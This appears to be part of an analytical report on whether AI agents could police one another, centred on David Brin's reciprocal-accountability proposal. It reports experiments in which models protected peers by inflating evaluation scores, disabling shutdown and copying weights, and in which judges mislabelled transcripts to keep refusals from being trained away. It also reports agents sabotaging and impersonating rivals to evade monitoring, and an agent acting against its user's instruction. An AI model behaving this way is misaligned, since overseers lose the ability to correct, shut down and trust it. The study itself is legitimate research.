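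This has the structure of a social dilemma, but the brief second-hand mention does not show that selection caused it. A careless default setting could also overload a site. Evidence of selection would have to show that operators with aggressive crawlers gained an advantage and that others then copied them.

OpenAI reports a similar failure inside its own network. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked out the service they were using to exchange messages. These agents were already sharing results and credentials, so their willingness to help each other did not stop them from overloading a resource they all used. The later mailboxes relieved crowding on the new board, but they also saved each owner from searching a long list. Sending fewer requests, by contrast, would have slowed each agent's own work for the benefit of all.

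### Records that could identify selection

Nearly all of the 1,200 agents ran on one model, and many read each other's messages, so they are closer to a single observation than to 1,200 independent ones. The figures allow only a rough comparison between the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for about 10 per cent of the transcripts that OpenAI selected for METR by searching for contact with the board, but only about 5 per cent of the attackers. It may have had a weaker tendency to attack, or more of its runs may have ended early.

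In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The attack therefore does not show how the same models would behave in ordinary use.

METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. To help answer this, researchers could give saved versions of the model from successive stages of training the same impossible task and access to a message board, and see whether later versions help other agents or join attacks more often. METR could not run the research model, but OpenAI has kept versions of it in restricted storage, so such a test may still be possible.

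Researchers could estimate from training logs how strong the selection was. Suppose agents use an improvised channel in 2 per cent of training runs and succeed in 60 per cent of those, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If behaviour spread in proportion to success, the share of runs using the channel would rise from 2 to about 3 per cent in one generation. If both groups succeeded equally often, selection would not change that share. Training a second model without rewarding runs that used improvised channels would show whether the behaviour appears anyway.

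To test whether a market selects for cooperative agents, researchers would need dated records of versions, prompts, customers and withdrawals, and a measure of how each agent treated others. Cooperative agents might gain customers because they are cheaper or more accurate, so a fair test would compare agents of similar price and quality that treat other agents differently. It would also have to include failed agents that are easy to miss, because an agent that lost its customers after other agents stopped dealing with it may leave no public record.

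## Proposals for AI agents to hold one another accountable

Some writers hope that AI agents could police each other once people can no longer keep up with them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack are a discouraging precedent, since none of them alerted a person. But nobody had given those agents a reason to report each other. The best-known proposal, by the science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin, tries to provide one.

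### Brin's proposal

Brin made the proposal in 2023 in Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He thinks people usually picture the future of AI in one of three ways: a few large institutions control it, it copies itself everywhere without limit, or it merges into a single all-powerful system. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and argues that none of them offers a way to hold an AI accountable. His alternative, reciprocal accountability, has several parts:

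- AI systems become separate individuals of roughly equal competitive strength.
- Each has a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a core stored in one specific piece of hardware. Most of its work can run elsewhere, but customers and rivals can contact the kernel to check who they are dealing with, as they might check a driving licence.
- A more capable system vouches for any system too simple to need its own kernel.
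- Systems that expose misconduct earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources.
- People, companies and other AIs refuse to do business with a system that won't verify its identity.

Under Brin's proposal, an AI could lose its kernel through a legal process or because the owner of the host computer disowned it. The AI would then have to find another trusted host or offer an improved version of itself. Brin doesn't say how trials would work. He sees no need to define every offence in advance, since rivals could report new kinds of misconduct as they appeared.

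The Wired essay discusses a central registry of AI identities, an idea from the identity consultant Guy Huntington. Brin doubts that regulation would work on its own, because legislation is slow and some countries and companies would opt out. He thinks a refusal to do business could spread much faster. He also expects his system to keep working as AI improves, because the watchers would improve too.

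Brin (2026) repeats the proposal and rejects the main alternatives, including kill switches and teaching AIs ethical values. He argues that AIs' training data will contain too many counterexamples to those values.

### Courts, markets and science as precedents

Brin bases his confidence on history. In the Wired essay, he argues that only competition under rules that limit cheating has ever restrained powerful people. Lawyers challenge lawyers in court, companies compete for customers, and scientists look for errors in each other's work. He admits that this has never worked perfectly and that cheats always try to corrupt it.

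*The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2009, argues that everybody needs critics because careful reasoning reduces a person's errors but never removes them. The same would apply to an AI that sincerely believed it was behaving well.

A post by the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with future technologies, traces the idea of powerful AIs keeping each other in check to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988. The post's writer knows of no earlier or more influential account.

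The historical examples show that rivals can expose each other's misconduct, but they depend on people who aren't competing. Opposing lawyers argue before a judge, and companies that cheat each other can end up in court. Rival scientists need journals and employers that respond when somebody finds an error. Brin's arena would need equivalents of these judges, journals and employers. Unlike AI agents, human rivals also can't copy themselves, so two expert witnesses are at least two different people.

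### A simple model of deterrence

A small model can show how much this difference matters. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real market. Suppose cheating gains an agent g, watchers catch it with probability p, and a cheat they catch pays a penalty F. Honesty is then the better choice if

p × F > g

Suppose an agent gains 1 by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the penalty for being caught is 2. Watchers then have to catch more than half of all cheating to deter it. Suppose there are five watchers and each notices 30 per cent of offences. If they notice things independently, all five miss an offence with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. Together they catch 83 per cent, so the expected penalty is 1.66, which is enough to deter cheating. If the five are copies that all notice the same things, they still catch only 30 per cent, and the expected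 penalty of 0.6 is too small to deter it.

Two independent watchers would be just enough, since together they catch 51 per cent. Five copies of one watcher would need a penalty above 3.3. Registering each copy with its own name and kernel would not help, because the copies would be identifiable but still share the same blind spots. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin asks for a diversity of types, designs and minds, and in this model that diversity matters more than the number of watchers.

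Watching takes effort, so agents may leave it to others, like the second-order free riders in models of punishment. Brin's rewards address this, and they also make bribery more expensive. If the watchers who report an offence share a reward R, five independent watchers who all agree in advance to stay silent give up 0.83R on average, so a cheat has to pay them at least that much. Bribing all five is unprofitable only if R exceeds 1.2 times the gain from cheating.

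A large reward would also let someone who owns both a cheat and a watcher profit by staging offences. The owner would gain 1 from the victim, pay the penalty F and collect the reward R, making a profit whenever R exceeded F − 1. With a penalty of 2, no reward is both large enough to prevent bribery and small enough to prevent staging. With a penalty of 3, any reward between 1.2 and 2 prevents both.

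Watchers also make mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of agents cheat, and the five watchers together catch 83 per cent of the cheats but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest agents. Only about 14 per cent of their accusations would be true. If each accused agent loses 2 units, then among 100 agents the 99 honest ones would together lose an average of 9.9 units, about six times the average loss for the one cheat.

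Requiring two watchers to make the same accusation independently would raise the share of true accusations to about 82 per cent. But the two watchers would catch only 47 per cent of cheating, so a penalty of 2 would no longer deter it, though a penalty of 3 would.

### How independent AI watchers are

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents running on the same model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

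Mixing models within a team may help agents hold one another accountable. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave teams of three agents a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to change the test. Teams combining GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The mixed teams also alerted a human 23 times, while the uniform teams did so ten times, all in one run and all about a broken editing tool.

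A gap of 19 to 14 would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the evidence for better detection is weak. The study also did not include teams of three Claude agents. Claude sent many of the warnings, so part of the difference may come from adding Claude rather than from mixing models.

A watcher must also recognise when another agent is lying. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. This fits Brin's expectation that watchers will improve, but because the liar was a script, the test doesn't show whether watchers improve faster than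 liars.

### Experiments on shielding other models

A watcher that notices misconduct may still not report it. In the model, when the penalty is 2, five independent watchers deter cheating only if each reports at least 43 per cent of the misconduct it notices. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, from a team led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that some AI models would report less than this in some circumstances.

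*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each tested model worked for a fictional company and had to evaluate another model or manage that model's weight files. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The instructions never mentioned protecting anyone. The tested model learned about its past dealings with the other model from documents it read during the task.

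All eight models protected their peers in some runs, by inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying weights to another server. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. These are the highest rates in particular scenarios, not averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, so the company would at least know that it lacked an honest evaluation.

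Models also protected uncooperative peers, but less often. This is a problem for any system in which agents report their regular partners. Suppose two agents cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8, and one sees the other cheat a stranger. If reporting the cheating would end their cooperation, the witness would lose 1 unit per round for an average of four more rounds. A reward would have to exceed 4 units to make up for this, but in the model, rewards above 2 made staged offences profitable. Because reciprocity gives partners a reason to shield each other, watchers that have no other dealings with the agents they watch would be safer.

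It is unclear why the models behaved this way. Kahn lists several possible causes, including role-play, patterns in the training data and an over-broad idea of harm. The researchers suggested "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). As of April 2026, Song's team had not tested whether models would protect human employees in the same way. If they would, solidarity among AIs is probably the wrong explanation. The experiment also doesn't test Brin's idea of rewarding honest reports, because the models had nothing to gain from making one.

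Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found a more selective kind of shielding. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would support mass surveillance. Other models then labelled whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". Each judge labelled every transcript five times under each condition.

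When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 27.8 per cent when the prompt mentioned no consequence, and to 16.7 per cent when the model was told that developers would train against the opposite label. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4 per cent under the first prompt to 3.3 per cent under the last. The transcripts stayed the same, so the change must come from what the judges read about the consequences.

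Judges from other companies were wrong less often under the first prompt, with error rates from 1.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 per cent for Kimi K2.6. This supports using judges from different developers, but Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking the companies because they had chosen behaviour that Claude models tend to consider morally important. Other judges might shield behaviour that matters more to them.

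Stricter definitions helped, but Mythos Preview's improvement was not the kind a marketplace would want. Its rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7 per cent mainly because it now failed to give a valid label in 75.6 per cent of cases, mostly by refusing. Under the stricter definitions, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 per cent of the time.

### Reporting people as well as AIs

Models sometimes report wrongdoing without being asked. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who had paid himself $35,000 and was hiding the payment from investors. It helped him alter the records in some runs, but in another it sent evidence to a lawyer and warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop.

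OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid both responses and require the model to refuse instead, because an AI acting as an enforcer may be wrong about its user. Brin's proposal would therefore need an official channel for reports and clear rules on who may use it. Without such a channel, selection would probably work against reporting, since users are likely to switch assistants if theirs informs on them.

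### Who decides whether an accusation is true

Brin leaves the design of the court open, but the outcome depends heavily on that design. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested an AI auditor that relied on reports from the agents involved. Six agents represented companies in a supply chain, from raw materials to retail. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, and the auditor had to identify where it came from.

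The auditor mostly repeated what the agents had suggested. In 59.5 per cent of one set of runs, with GPT-4.1 mini operating the supply chain, no agent named the true source of the fault. The auditor found it in only 4.1 per cent of these cases, much worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the same auditor read the original documents instead, it found the source in 60.3 per cent of them.

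The auditor also repeated false alarms. In nearly 8,000 runs with no fault and no complaint, it accused nobody. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4 per cent of runs with one model operating the chain and 62.6 per cent with the other. The auditor's agreement with an accuser therefore adds little evidence, because the auditor is repeating the accusation.

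Arslan removed the line in which agents named a suspect but kept their observations. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1 to 45.2 per cent when the agents had named the wrong suspect, and fell from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent when they had named the right one. By these figures, removing the line improves overall accuracy if agents' suspicions are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both more capable auditors, also did better without the line when the agents were wrong.

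Rivals may also accuse each other too readily. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same software in different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed the others were deliberately sabotaging their work. A court could discourage hasty accusations by fining accusers who turn out to be wrong. If a watcher earned 1.5 for a true accusation and lost 1.5 for a false one, it would gain on average only by accusing when it was more than 50% sure, so it would stay silent about some real offences.

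### Unequal strength and false identities

Agents of roughly equal strength can punish each other by refusing to deal, but a much stronger agent may not need the partners it loses. Brin's rewards could create such an agent. If each confirmed report earned a watcher 5 per cent more computing power, its power would double after about 15 reports. It might then catch cheats more easily and earn still more. Paying watchers in money that their owners had to pass on, or capping the computing power they could earn, would slow this growth, though someone would have to enforce the cap.

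Equal strength does not guarantee order either. The three copies in Anthropic's software experiment locked each other out of accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. These agents had no registered identities, rewards or court, so the experiment did not test how rivals would behave in Brin's arena.

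Some of them also impersonated each other. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Brin wants to tie each identity to hardware because he expects cheats to forge purely digital ones. That would make impersonation harder as long as other agents checked the identity behind each action. But it would show only which machine an agent's identity was tied to. The owner could still change the model or instructions behind the same kernel, or rent the kernel to somebody else.

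Letting a banned AI return as a "revised version" also brings back the problem of agents escaping a bad reputation by taking new identities, unless the hardware makes each new identity expensive enough to deter this.

### Whether order among AIs would protect people

A system that kept AIs honest with each other could still fail to protect people, because it could also enforce a price cartel. In the two-firm market described earlier, each firm gained about 11.5 units per period from high prices. To persuade one firm's agent to expose the other, a reward would have to exceed the firm's total gain over the periods the collusion would otherwise have lasted.

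Brin wants AIs to report behaviour that people consider harmful, and he expects people to keep helping to define what counts as harm. This could protect people as long as people control the rewards and penalties. If AIs controlled those incentives, an AI would have little reason to report a crime whose only victims were human.

The Foresight Institute quotes a more basic objection to Brin's idea from the writer Michael Anissimov. He argues that people care about belonging to a society because they evolved in social groups, and that an AI might not care at all unless its designers made it care. The institute replies that AIs wouldn't need to care, because taking part in civilisation brings such large advantages that it would be their only rational choice.

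That reply, like the reciprocity that Hendrycks discusses, holds only while AIs need people. AIs that no longer needed people might still want a well-ordered society, but one in which people had no say. Brin suggests in the Wired essay that AIs might cooperate in return for citizenship, but this also assumes that people still have something AIs want.

### Which parts of the proposal exist

Several parts of the proposal exist in some form, but mostly as separate research projects.

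The other parts depend on identity. According to the Wired essay, Huntington considers existing online identity systems inadequate for AIs that can produce many copies and variants. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) suggests a credit system in which agents refuse or sanction others based on their IDs, which closely resembles the refusal to do business that Brin proposes. The paper also proposes "warden" agents that watch for deception by other agents.

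Responsibility is also hard to assign when many agents contribute to a harm. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) points out that the usual documentation for AI models describes one model at a time and doesn't cover responsibility spread over several agents, behaviour that changes over time, or small harms that add up. The paper proposes tracing harmful patterns such as collusion through a network and then adjusting the agents' goals or policies. This could change the agents' future behaviour, but it wouldn't compensate anyone harmed.

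*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that an agent's provider pay a deposit, which is used to compensate the affected user once an independent verifier confirms a violation. The system works with two existing agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. The deposit solves the problem of how to fine a program by placing the penalty on a company that has money to lose.

But the deposit also limits the penalty. To deter an offence that gains 1 unit, the deposit must exceed 1.2 units if watchers catch 83 per cent of cheating, and 3.3 units if they catch 30 per cent. An agent that cheats a hundred users at once could gain 100 units, so a deposit large enough for one offence would hardly deter it. If the insurance covered only the user whose assistant had booked too many tables, the restaurants left with empty tables would also receive nothing.

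| Part of the proposal | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate AIs of similar strength | No mechanism keeps them equal |
| Identity tied to hardware | Proposed by Brin |
| AIs that watch other AIs | In use, for example as judges in training and monitoring |
| Rewards for exposing misconduct | Proposed by Brin, but not tested in the shielding experiments |
| Refusal to deal with unverified agents | Proposed, including as a credit system based on agent IDs |
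| Penalties | Deposit-backed insurance that works with two agents |
| A court for disputes between agents | Brin leaves the design open |

Anthropic writes that agents now enter markets with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Researchers could first test Brin's proposal in a simulated market. They could give watcher agents from several developers access to original records, reward accurate reports, and plant a known number of offences among both the watchers' regular partners and strangers. They could then measure how often the watchers report real offences, how often they accuse honest agents, and whether users who choose agents by their earnings keep the watchers that report offences.
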